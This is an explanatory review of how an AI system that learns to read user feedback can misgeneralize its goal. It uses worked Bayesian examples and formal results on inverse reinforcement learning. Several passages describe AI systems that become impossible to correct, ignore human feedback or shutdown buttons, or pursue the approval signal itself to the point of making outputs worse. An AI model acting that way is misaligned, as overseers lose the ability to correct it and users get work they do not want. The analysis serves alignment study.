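# Learned interpretation of feedback as a source of goal misgeneralization

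## What it means for an assistant to learn how to read feedback

AI assistants have to infer what users want from what users say and do. Suppose a user asks a chat assistant to shorten a cover letter, and the assistant cuts the one paragraph she cared about. She types "ok thank you!", closes the window and pastes the paragraph back in herself. An assistant that treats thanks as approval counts this as evidence that she prefers her letters without that paragraph. If it remembers past sessions, it will skillfully cut the same sort of paragraph from her next letter.

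During training, an assistant learns what feedback means from the people who give it. If later users express the same wishes in other ways, the assistant may competently pursue a goal that none of them holds.

*Feedback* is anything a person says or does that carries information about what they want, including ratings, corrections, replies, demonstrations and even silence. A *reading* is the assistant's mapping, explicit or not, from feedback to a conclusion about what the person wants. The *training partner* is whoever supplied the feedback during training, whether a paid annotator, a simulated user or another model. The *user* is the person the assistant serves afterwards. A person's *signalling habit* is how likely they are to give each possible piece of feedback, given what they want. The woman with the cover letter thanks people whether or not she is pleased, so her thanks carry different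 information from those of a training partner who gives thanks only when pleased.

Researchers read thanks as approval. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, told a language model to count "Thank you" as positive when sorting the feedback in a large set of chat logs. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) also takes gratitude as a sign of satisfaction with the previous answer. Most of the time this is reasonable. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which classifies messages to ChatGPT, describes thank-yous as social sign-offs that often close a successful exchange. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three models on responses that had drawn positive feedback, a human rater preferred the results to the original models' output in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons, although the originals had no training as assistants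 and so were easy to improve on. But Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that many of the requests that led to praise in one collection of logs were attempts to make the model break its rules, with the user praising it to encourage it. So thanks and praise are decent evidence across many users but can be poor evidence about a particular person.

The usual formal picture of this situation is the *assistance game*. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the researchers who introduced it, explained it on the podcast AXRP as a game between a human player and an AI player who share a goal, where the person knows the goal and the system has to learn it through their interactions. An early formal version is *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which Hadfield-Menell wrote with Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues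 (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, set it out as follows. A parameter θ encodes the goal. The human acts according to π_H(a | s, θ), the probability of each action a given the state of the world s and the goal. The assistant acts according to π_R(a | h), where h is the history of states and of both players' actions. Both receive the same reward, which depends on θ, but θ does not appear among the assistant's inputs. Apart from what it assumes at the outset, then, the assistant can learn about the goal only from the human's behaviour, and what that behaviour reveals depends on π_H. In this notation π_H is the person's signalling habit. (A more recent treatment, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), lets the preference change from one round to the next.)

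Laidlaw and colleagues built such a game in Minecraft, where a person builds a house and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. In one episode, the assistant made the walls too tall. The human broke a single block, and the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. That inference is sound if people break blocks to correct mistakes, but if the player had been making a window, the assistant might have removed the top of the wall by mistake. The assistant helped real players in the study, so it interpreted their actions well enough there, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant that fails to understand how humans communicate could perform poorly with real people.

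### Goal misgeneralization

*Goal misgeneralization* is a failure in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though its training feedback was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good outcomes. In the paper's best-known example, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles as well as before, but it ran past the coin and stopped at the right-hand end. Going right and getting the coin had earned identical rewards throughout training, so the reward gave no evidence of which goal was intended. Placing the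 coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this failure.

Their formal definition requires that reward in the new environment be low, and that the system's behaviour there be more probable under a model of agents that pursue some reward than under a model of policies that pursue nothing in particular. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition that covers any learning system. The system must have the capabilities that the intended goal requires in the new setting, and the test for this is whether a little tuning would make it perform well. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal and not the intended one. This definition does not require that the system represent a goal internally or want anything.

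The requirement that feedback be correct distinguishes goal misgeneralization from *specification gaming*, where the designers reward the wrong thing and the system learns it. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps it had learned to be informative from harmless questions and applied that goal to harmful ones. But OpenAI had told its annotators to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have rewarded answers like that one. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right.

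Losing competence is different from competently pursuing the wrong goal. An agent whose view of its world was turned upside down got stuck near the top of the map and wasn't pursuing anything. With its view intact, the same agent competently followed a bad guide and incurred repeated penalties. The distinction matters for remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a system plans with a biased idea of what is rewarding, improving its understanding of how the world works can make things worse, because it then plans more ably towards the wrong end.

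In the version of the cover letter example at issue here, the training partners said thank you only when they meant it and the assistant learned from them correctly, yet it now edits skilfully towards a letter its user does not want. Two other failures are different. If annotators gave high marks to edits they privately disliked, the training feedback was wrong. If the assistant produces gibberish when it meets an unfamiliar phrase, it has lost competence.

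This assistant's behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization under the definition given by Shah and colleagues, as long as a little tuning would correct its reading of feedback. The definition concerns behaviour, so the case counts even if the assistant has the right goal internally and merely a false belief about what "thank you" means, as it might. The assistant in their hypothetical example fails at a different point. It learned to schedule meetings before the COVID-19 pandemic for a woman who liked restaurants, and it keeps pressing restaurants on her after she has asked for a video call. It may understand her fully and still pursue the old goal. An assistant that misreads feedback would go wrong earlier, in working out what she had asked for.

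### Where the reading comes from

Assistants learn to interpret feedback in two places. The first is the *reward model*, a program that scores behaviour in place of human judgement during training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes how people give feedback, the reward model learns from it what they intend, and the agent then trains on the reward model's scores. For chat assistants, the feedback has typically been annotators' choices between two answers. A common way to fit the model assumes that an annotator picks answer A over answer B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the score. This formula already interprets the feedback, because it assumes that annotators' choices depend only on the gap in scores, with the higher-scoring answer winning more often as the gap grows. If annotators choose longer answers because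 length looks like effort, the fitted model will give longer answers higher scores.

The second place is the assistant itself, which has to react to people within a conversation. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) shows two commercial models that had each given a long explanation and then received the message "be concise". One rewrote its explanation in a few lines. The other promised to keep its responses concise from then on but didn't shorten the explanation. The paper treats the first reaction as the obviously intended one. Most users would probably agree, though someone setting rules for a long session might not. Either way, training had left the two models with different interpretations of the same message.

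A system can learn to react in this way through *meta-learning*, which means training across many tasks so that the system acquires a procedure for learning new ones. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes two nested loops. The inner loop computes φ = f_w(D), where D is the data the system has gathered so far in its current task, w is the set of weights it carries from task to task, and φ is the set of adjustments that suit its behaviour to the current task. The outer loop changes w slowly, over many tasks, so that the behaviour f_w produces earns more reward on average. The survey gives the example of a robot chef trained in many kitchens. The robot learns how to get to know a kitchen, so that in a new one it quickly finds the pots. The survey also notes that the procedure fits the training tasks and may generalize less well to others.

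Both loops can run in a single neural network, as in RL², a design that *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes. The network's weights change only once every several episodes, while its internal activity changes from moment to moment and does the fast adapting. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that the inner procedure can keep learning after the weights are frozen, and that it can have very different properties from the outer procedure that shaped it. A deployed assistant with frozen weights can therefore still adapt to its user, using a procedure fixed during training.

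For an assistant, the new setting is a new person giving feedback. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini et al., 2026) applies meta-learning to conversation. A student model tries to solve a problem, typically in mathematics, while a teacher model with private information, such as the correct answer, comments on its attempts. The inner loop is the conversation, in which the student adjusts to the comments without any change to its weights. The outer loop rewards the student when the conversation reaches a correct solution, which reinforces the conversational moves that led there. The teacher's way of commenting stays fixed throughout training, so the student has a strong incentive to learn what this teacher's remarks imply, and much less incentive to find out whether someone else means the same by them.

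### The bootstrapping problem

Leike and colleagues noted in 2018 that people are generally poor at training agents with plain numerical rewards. People tend to reward steps towards the goal, and to reward the same action differently depending on how the agent has been behaving. The researchers reasoned that, in the longer term, algorithms should learn to adapt to the way people actually give feedback. But if an algorithm has to learn how to interpret feedback from feedback itself, it is learning from something it cannot yet interpret.

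Their answer is to start with well-established forms of feedback, such as choices between two options and demonstrations of a task, and use those to teach new forms. They suggest *recursive reward modeling* as one way to do this. An agent trained on a simpler task helps the user judge the agent being trained on a harder one. They call it an important open question whether mistakes grow or shrink along such a chain. The question is especially pressing for learned interpretations of feedback, since an error in interpreting the first forms would affect everything taught with them.

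The programme also assumes that machines can learn users' intentions accurately enough, based on the intuition that most humans can learn other people's. But humans manage this mainly with people like themselves. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) tested people and models on taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which a taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time" and expect the passenger to insist on paying. Where the situation called for taarof, native speakers responded appropriately 81.8% of the time and non-Iranians 42.3%. None of the five language models, which are old by now, scored above 42%. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6% when the same scenes were in Persian, which suggests that it could interpret many of them as Persian speakers would but did not do so in English.

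The teacher-and-student experiments of 2026 avoid the bootstrapping problem in another way. Cook and colleagues reward the student for a correct final answer in mathematics or code, which a program can check, so the outer loop doesn't require interpreting anyone's remarks. This works well where a checker exists, but no program can check whether a cover letter kept the paragraph its author cared about. Even in mathematics, a correct answer shows only that the student made good use of this particular teacher.

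No study has yet isolated the whole failure in an assistant that serves people, in which the assistant learns to read feedback from a training partner's habits, meets a new user whose habits differ, and skillfully pursues the wrong goal. The evidence comes from separate literatures: formal results, research on meta-learning, experiments with trained agents, experiments with language models, studies of how people give feedback, records from deployed assistants, and tests of remedies.

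## The argument, with a worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the argument an exact form. Suppose that a user with some goal g sends a signal s, such as a word of thanks. The assistant should then believe in g in proportion to

P(s | g) × P(g)

where P(g) is how probable the goal seemed before the signal came, and P(s | g) is the probability that a person with that goal would send that signal. Dividing by the total over all the candidate goals turns these products into probabilities. P(s | g) is the person's signalling habit, which assistance games write as π_H. The assistant has no direct access to the user's habit. It uses an estimate that it learned from its training partners, and this estimate is its reading of feedback. A neural network need not do this sum anywhere inside it. The formula still describes the network well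 if feedback changes its behaviour roughly as the sum would.

The argument has four steps.

1. Several readings fit the training feedback equally well.
2. Training selects one of them.
3. Some later users have signalling habits for which the selected reading is wrong.
4. The assistant infers the wrong goal from what these users say and do, and serves that goal competently.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity in the first step with a toy example. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice from two of her past choices. It assumes she weighs cost, stops and night travel. Both times, she chose a non-stop night flight over flights with a stop. Alice's true weights are −5 for a stop, −3 for a night flight and −1 for each unit of cost. But weights of −5, +2 and +1 predict both choices just as well, and an assistant that happens to learn them books Alice the worst flight on the next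 list.

That assistant correctly assumes that Alice picks the flight she likes best, but it is wrong about what she likes. The interpretation of feedback can be ambiguous in the same way. If all the training partners speak plainly, the rule "'fine' means satisfied" fits their feedback as well as the rule "'fine' means satisfied when a plain speaker says it". The two rules differ only for a user who speaks some other way. Shah and colleagues point out that a learned goal can depend in unwanted ways on any feature that stayed fixed during training, such as the absence of a pandemic or of a major war. The way training partners talk could be another such feature.

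According to Shah and colleagues, the reading that training selects depends on the biases of the training method and on chance, such as the network's random starting weights. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training may favour a system that pursues a stand-in for the intended objective, as long as the stand-in tracks that objective reliably during training, because a stand-in can need less computation and a shorter description. Their argument is informal and concerns objectives, but it also gives a reason to expect training to select simpler readings. For example, "'fine' means satisfied" is a much shorter rule than a model of how different people use the word.

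This is probably the least secure step for language models. They were trained on a lot of dialogue in which "fine" means "not fine", so the better reading may already be easily available to them. But they may not use it, as DeepSeek V3's uneven handling of Persian politeness showed.

### Three "fine"s

This example and its numbers are invented. An assistant edits a user's cover letters, and she replies to each edit with "fine" or something else. She has one of two goals: she is satisfied with this way of editing, or she wants changes to it. The assistant's training partners said "fine" with probability 0.8 when they were satisfied and 0.1 when they wanted changes, and the assistant learned these probabilities exactly.

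The new user is less direct. When she is satisfied, she says "fine" with probability 0.5, because she often says something warmer about a letter she likes. When she wants changes, she says "fine" with probability 0.7, because she doesn't like to complain.

The two goals start out equally likely. Each "fine" raises the assistant's odds that she is satisfied by a factor of 8 (0.8/0.1). Someone who knew her habit would instead multiply the odds by about 0.71 (0.5/0.7).

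| Number of "fine"s | Assistant's belief that she is satisfied | Correct belief, given her habit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.889 | 0.417 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.338 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.267 |

After three replies, the assistant is almost certain that she likes its edits, but the odds are nearly three to one that she doesn't. Its arithmetic and its training feedback were both correct. It will now competently edit her fourth letter in the same way. The error starts with the first "fine", which should have lowered the assistant's belief that she likes its edits to below one half and given it a reason to ask her.

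The calculation assumes that her replies are independent given her goal. Real replies from one person tend to resemble each other, and an assistant that allowed for this would still grow confident in the wrong conclusion, but more slowly. An assistant that gave even odds to the partners' habit and hers would reach only 0.65 after three "fine"s.

### Why more feedback may not help

When a trained system fails in a new setting, feedback from that setting can usually correct it. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin could learn to go to it by training on levels with the coin in other places, because reaching the coin earned the same reward wherever the coin was. An assistant that misreads its user may have no such independent signal, because it interprets the user's corrections with the same faulty understanding they are meant to fix.

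Suppose the indirect user wants changes and replies ten times in her usual proportions, with seven "fine"s and three other replies. The training partners gave other replies with probability 0.2 when satisfied and 0.9 when they wanted changes, so each of those three replies multiplies the assistant's odds that she is satisfied by 2/9. After also counting the seven "fine"s, the assistant puts those odds at about 23,000 to one. The correct probability that she is satisfied, given the same ten replies, is 0.31.

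Her "fine" is evidence that she wants changes, but the assistant can make the same kind of error with a user whose "fine" is evidence of satisfaction. For this assistant, the break-even rate is about 42%. If a user who wants changes says "fine" more often than that, the assistant will in the long run become certain that she is satisfied, however often she says "fine" when she really is. For example, a user might say "fine" 90% of the time when satisfied and 50% of the time when she wants changes. The assistant is right about which of her replies suggest satisfaction and which don't, but it gives "fine" too much weight, and over enough replies that is sufficient to make it certain she is satisfied when she wants changes.

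The error prevents its own correction only to the extent that the user lacks another signal that the assistant reads correctly. If she writes "put the second paragraph back", nearly any assistant will do so, but it may treat the request as an exception and not revise its reading of her earlier "fine"s. After three "fine"s, the assistant puts the odds that she is satisfied at 512 to one. To bring that belief below one half, a new signal would have to be more than 512 times as likely from a person who wants changes as from a satisfied one. A blunt complaint might be that strong, but this user tends to avoid them. The woman in the earlier cover letter example pasted her paragraph back without a word, so her assistant received no correction.

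In related research on assistance games, *Human Control* (2023) observes that an agent has an incentive to follow a human who gives optimal instructions, but may ignore instructions if the human is less rational or if the agent started with inaccurate prior beliefs. Inaccurate priors make instructions less able to correct important errors. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, analyses an agent with a sign error in its representation of the reward, and argues that many other faults in an agent's model could also stop it from responding to corrections. It adds that a shutdown button exists for the case in which every other assurance has failed, so a design that works only when the agent's model is sound defeats the button's purpose. The letter-editing assistant has in effect made a sign error about the word "fine", which it counts eight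 to one in favour of satisfaction when it should count it slightly against.

Asher and Hunter (2022), in *When learning becomes impossible*, analyse a similar trap in people, which they call interpretive blindness. Their learner weighs two hypotheses about a news source. One gives the source's reports a probability of 0.8, the other gives them 0.2, and the learner starts with 60% confidence in the first. As the source keeps publishing, that confidence rises to 86%, then 96%, then 99%, even though the only evidence is the source's own output. Asher and Hunter prove that if the learner also distrusts whatever the favoured source leaves out, evidence from elsewhere eventually has no effect on its beliefs.

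Their subject is people who learn from testimony, so this is only a parallel. It fits better when an assistant keeps learning how to interpret feedback from its own conclusions. Such an assistant takes "fine" to mean satisfaction, records the exchange as another case of a satisfied person saying "fine", and trusts the word more next time. If its interpretation is frozen after training, the assistant still grows more confident in its belief about this user, as in the ten replies above, but the interpretation itself gets no worse.

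### Earlier statements of the idea

Parts of this argument are several years old. Hubinger and colleagues ask how a system that searches for ways to meet its own objective could come to serve the objective it was trained on. Training might build that objective into the system, or the system might learn about the training objective as a fact about the world, and its own objective might "point to" that fact. They call the second kind of system *corrigibly aligned* and count it as robustly aligned. They see one advantage in that it needs a shorter description than a system with the objective built in, because it can pick up parts of the objective from its surroundings each time it runs.

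An assistant that learns from feedback works much like this. Its weights contain a way of finding out what the user wants for her cover letter, rather than the wishes themselves, so it points to those wishes only as accurately as it interprets her feedback. Hubinger and colleagues come close to this point elsewhere in the paper. They consider building a system around a separate component that predicts the training objective, and warn that a learned model of that objective would still be underdetermined outside the training distribution. They also note that a system that points faithfully to its training objective may not be pointing to what its programmers intended.

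One requirement of Abram Demski's 2020 research agenda on *learning normativity* is that feedback be *reinterpretable*. The system should hold rich hypotheses about what feedback means, so that it can recognize corrupt feedback and extract information from imperfect feedback. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* explains that letting people mark their feedback as uncertain isn't enough, because people can have systematic biases, and untangling those requires a system that can revise its interpretation of the feedback. Demski wants feedback to be reinterpretable at every level, so that the system also learns how to learn what feedback means. Since people can comment explicitly on only a limited number of levels, lessons from one level have to carry over to the others.

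*Recursive Quantilizers II* describes a tension between two requirements. *Robust listening* means that people can always correct the system if it goes wrong. *Arbitrary reinterpretation* means that the system can completely revise its view of what their feedback meant. The two conflict because a system that can interpret feedback in any way can ignore all of it. Demski proposes selecting systems in rounds. Human feedback, taken literally, selects a first set of question-answering systems. These help select the next set, using a subtler idea of what the humans meant, and so on. People keep control because their literal feedback always shapes the first round.

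Demski acknowledges that in the practical version of this proposal, a partly trained system "can easily stop listening to human feedback on important matters" where it is sure that people are mistaken. In the early stages, Demski would often restart training from scratch with the new feedback included rather than trust the existing system to understand it. Demski also doubts the selection method itself, since errors could build up from round to round. A revisable reading therefore removes one form of the self-protecting error, in which an assistant with a fixed reading misunderstands the user's correction, but allows another, in which the assistant may understand the words and find a reason to discount them.

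### A false belief or a wrong goal?

One could object that none of this involves a wrong goal. The assistant is trying to give the user the letter she would like, but it has a false belief about which letter that is. Similarly, a doctor who misdiagnoses a patient is still trying to heal her.

The case counts as goal misgeneralization either way under Shah and colleagues' behavioural definition. The objection has more force in the terms of Hubinger and colleagues, who distinguish the objective a system actively uses from its *behavioural objective*, the one an ideal observer would infer from its conduct. This assistant may be using exactly the right objective, but an observer watching it work on letter after letter would infer that it aims at edits the user dislikes.

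The objection is strongest when evidence can still correct the false belief. A doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis, for example, will usually revise it after seeing test results. But when the assistant's interpretation of "fine" is fixed, it has no uncertainty about what the word means, so it treats nothing the user does as evidence about that. The belief then functions much like a goal, because it determines which outcomes the assistant works towards and persists however much else the assistant learns about her. It would be odd to call this merely a factual mistake when no fact the user can supply will change it.

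The objector has a good point about remedies, however. If the assistant would change its interpretation of the feedback once someone explained the user's habit, then the explanation is enough to fix the problem, but it would not fix an assistant that pursued a bad goal for its own sake. This is a reason to distinguish the two cases even if both are goal misgeneralization.

### Is it just distribution shift?

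Machine learning researchers have long studied distribution shift, in which a system meets situations after training that differ from those it trained on. A user with unfamiliar habits counts as an example. Shah and colleagues treat goal misgeneralization as part of the wider problem of robustness, but set it apart because the system's behaviour stays coherent and can therefore do more harm than random errors.

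But this shift is unusually hard to detect. If half of the training partners' replies came when they were satisfied and half when they wanted changes, they said "fine" 45% of the time overall. A user who says it with probability 0.3 when satisfied and 0.6 when she wants changes also says it 45% of the time, if she too is satisfied half the time. Her letters, requests and vocabulary can all match the training data, down to the frequency of each word, so comparing new inputs with old ones would not reveal that "fine", which was a sign of satisfaction in training, is now a sign that the user wants changes.

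The company running the assistant could be misled in the same way. Suppose it estimates satisfaction from its logs, using the figures for the training partners, and all its customers are like the indirect user in the worked example. If they are all satisfied, "fine" makes up 50% of their replies, and the company estimates that 57% are satisfied. If they all want changes, "fine" makes up 70%, and the estimate rises to 86%. Releasing a worse version of the assistant to these customers would therefore raise the company's satisfaction figures, whereas most kinds of distribution shift lower the score that people are watching.

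This arithmetic shows only that the failure is possible. How often it happens depends on how much people's habits vary in practice and on whether training produces readings as rigid as the one in the example.

### Telling misreading from indifference

An assistant might also give a user the wrong letter because her wishes don't affect what it does. Shah and colleagues imagine a restaurant scheduler like this, which falsely tells its user that vaccinated people can't catch COVID, and she gives in. An indifferent assistant and one that misreads its user can look the same for a long time.

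To test whether the assistant is misreading the user's feedback, researchers could keep her goal and messages the same and change only what the assistant knows about her habit. They could tell it, for instance, that she says "fine" 50% of the time when she is satisfied and 70% of the time when she wants changes. If the assistant had been misreading her, its belief that she is satisfied after three "fine"s should drop from 0.998 to about 0.267, and it should start asking questions or edit differently. An indifferent assistant would carry on as before. Telling the assistant what she wants would be a weaker test of how it treats her feedback, because an assistant that complies may only be following a direct instruction.

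The same experiment would expose a third kind of assistant, whose goal is the signal itself. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding system, trained on human approval, whose real aim is to have people click "merge" on its work. The equivalent here would be an assistant that aims to get the user to say "fine". Once it learned that this user says "fine" more often when she is unhappy, it would have a reason to make her letters worse.

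The researchers would first have to check that the assistant had understood what they told it, perhaps by asking it to predict her next reply. They could also look for its belief about her goal in the network's internal activity, if their methods were good enough.

Results from existing experiments can be hard to interpret without a test like this. For example, the agent that followed a bad guide received its past rewards, including penalties, as an input. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as imitating the demonstration, but it would have behaved the same way if it had taken the guide's path as reliable evidence of the right route and given the penalties no weight.

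## Formal results on reading people wrongly

The assistant that took "fine" for satisfaction was badly wrong about its user. It is less clear whether small errors also matter, and which errors do the most damage. Researchers have studied these questions mathematically, mostly in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. An assistant's *human model* is its assumption about how people behave given what they want, and it is *misspecified* when it doesn't match the actual person. In most of this work, researchers write the human model by hand, and the assistant is a robot watching someone move around. A reading that an assistant learns from its training partners is also a human model, so the theorems apply to it wherever their assumptions hold, but they can't show how often training produces a wrong one.

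### Noisy rationality

The standard human model is *noisy rationality*, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | g) ∝ exp(β Q(a; g))

Q(a; g) is how well action a serves goal g, including its later consequences. The number β sets how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect choice. If Q is one point higher for one of two actions, she picks that action 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5. The usual formula for annotators' choices between two answers is this model with β = 1. A robot interprets someone's behaviour by applying Bayes' rule to the model.

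The noisily rational model can be wrong in some ways without doing harm. If the robot assumes the wrong β but watches the same person for long enough, it still learns the product βQ, so the mistake only rescales its estimate of Q and doesn't change how it ranks behaviours. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the model tolerates a wrong β in this sense. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the model tolerates many kinds of misspecification, while a model in which people always choose optimally tolerates none.

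These guarantees assume that the robot has seen the person's whole pattern of behaviour. After only a few observations, a robot that assumes too high a β will be overconfident. A wrong β is also a mild error, because it changes how careful people seem but not which action they favour for a given goal. The user who wants changes but says "fine" favours a different reply than the training partners would, and no value of β can account for that.

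### Literal and pragmatic readings

The basic noisy-rationality model describes a person who pursues a goal without thinking about who is watching. A robot that assumes this model gives her behaviour a *literal reading*. But a person who knows that a robot is learning from her may be a *pedagogic user*, someone who chooses her actions partly to inform it. A robot that allows for this gives her behaviour a *pragmatic reading*.

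*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the difference between literal and pedagogic people with a robot that has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. Pavement is always allowed. When the grass is also allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees her take the pavement. On a literal reading, this had probability 1/2 if grass is allowed and 1 if it isn't, so the robot's belief that grass is allowed falls from 1/2 to 1/3. On a pragmatic reading the belief falls to 0, because someone who was teaching would have used the grass. If she was teaching, the literal robot has drawn too weak a conclusion. If she simply happened to take the pavement, the pragmatic robot has become certain of something she never meant to convey.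 Should she cross the grass tomorrow, it will see something that it had ruled out. (A model with some noise in it would leave the robot a little doubt.)

The pragmatic reading clearly helps when it fits the person's behaviour. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) develops it for assistance games and tests it in a simulated kitchen, where a robot helps a person cook without knowing which recipe she wants. In one episode she wants soup, but the robot expects salad. She waits one turn instead of adding spinach. The pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added it, and switches to soup. The literal robot sees the same behaviour but never works out what she wants.

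With four recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic robot and a pedagogic person cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for the literal robot and a literal person. At β = 1, the person's choices were so noisy that both pairs did badly, at 29% and 24% respectively. This comparison changes both partners, and each robot had a correct model of its partner. It therefore shows how much a pair can gain from understanding each other well, but not what happens when the robot relies on a wrong model of the person.

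Fisac and colleagues also point out that a pair can reach more than one such understanding. A person might press a blue button to ask for a blue object and a red button for a red one, but the opposite code works just as well if both partners use it. A robot that has learned one code and meets a person who uses the other will competently fetch the wrong object every time. This is the simplest form of the failure that concerns assistants. They note that people tend to converge on the most obvious code, which should help with coloured buttons, but it's less obvious whether a phrase like "not bad" is praise.

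### Which mistake is safer?

If a robot can't tell whether a person is teaching it, it has to risk one mistake or the other. Milli and Dragan prove that the literal reading is the safer bet on average. Write H₀ for the literal person and H₁ for the pedagogic one, R₀ for the literal robot and R₁ for the pragmatic one, and U for the payoff that a pair shares. R₀ is the best possible response to H₀. H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. R₁ is the best possible response to H₁. Then

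U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes three lines:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀).
2. H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, so U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀).
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

A literal robot with a pedagogic person therefore never does worse than a pragmatic robot with a literal person. The proof requires only that the pedagogic person do no worse with this particular robot than if she weren't teaching. A user who has learned to signal to other people, or to a different assistant, may confuse a literal robot more than someone who isn't signalling, in which case the second line fails.

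Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data that Ho and colleagues collected from 60 online workers in 2016. The workers moved through grids towards a goal worth 10 points, over tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or subtracted 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some workers earned money only for their own points. The others knew that a learner would see their route and then play a similar game, and they also earned a bonus for the learner's points. The second group was more likely to visit several safe colours or to loop over safe tiles repeatedly. The robots' task was to infer the reward function from each route.

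As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with literal workers than the literal robot did with workers who were teaching. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with workers who were teaching, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. The theorem predicts the opposite, so real teachers must have behaved differently from the model of teaching, even though it was a leading model from cognitive science with parameters fitted to the same data.

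Part of the explanation is that people vary, so a robot with a good model of the average teacher can still misread many individuals. The teaching model was the better description of only 70.0% of the workers in the teaching group, and the rest looked literal. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mix, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They also simulated people who each blend the two styles. The pragmatic robot was 97% accurate when everyone had the same even blend, but its accuracy again fell to 90% when the blend was fitted to each person.

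This variation doesn't explain the whole result, because a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan infer that people also depart from the model in unidentified ways, and that the literal robot is more robust to those too. This is a reason to prefer simple readings, at least for demonstrations in small grids. Written feedback gives people many more ways to depart from a model than these demonstrations do.

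### Predicting people better but understanding them worse

One might hope to repair the pragmatic robot by giving it a more accurate human model. Milli and Dragan gave it the blended model, which predicted the workers' routes far better, but its guesses about the reward were no more accurate. They use a small example to show how a model can even predict people better and infer their goals worse. Here is their example with the labels changed to fit an assistant, which has seen nine users respond to its work:

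| What the user wanted | Praise | Silence | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Changes | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In two human models, satisfied users give praise with probability 2/3 and stay silent with probability 1/3. In Model 1, users who want changes correct the assistant with probability 2/3 and stay silent with probability 1/3, exactly as in the data. Model 2 swaps those two numbers. Given what each user wanted, Model 1 assigns the nine responses a probability of (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, or about 0.0033. Model 2 assigns them (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008, so Model 1 predicts the responses better by a factor of four.

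Now suppose the assistant has to infer what each user wanted, starting from even odds. Praise and corrections settle the matter under both models, so only the three silences count. Model 1 treats silence as uninformative and gives the truth a probability of 1/2 each time, for a total of (1/2)³ = 0.125. Model 2 treats silence as two-to-one evidence that the user wants changes, which gives (1/3)(2/3)² ≈ 0.148. The worse predictor is better at inferring goals. (Milli and Dragan print the last exponent as 3, which would give 0.099 and contradict their claim, but the nine cases give 2.)

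The result depends on a second error, which is that both models start from even odds that a user wanted changes, when six of the nine users did. If they start from the correct odds of two to one, Model 1 scores 0.148 and Model 2 only 0.128. Model 2 gave too much weight to silence, which happened to offset the wrong starting odds. An assistant's errors can cancel in the same way, so correcting one of them may make its conclusions worse.

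### A literal reader that its user cannot correct

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) argue against the literal reading in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. In their example, a person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. A wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block, then the robot places the last. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong block loses one.

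Let b be the robot's initial belief that she wants the wide shape, and suppose she places her block at the side. A perfectly rational literal person always does this if she wants the wide shape. If she wants the tall one, she can begin with either block, so she does it half the time. The literal robot's new belief in the wide shape is therefore

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

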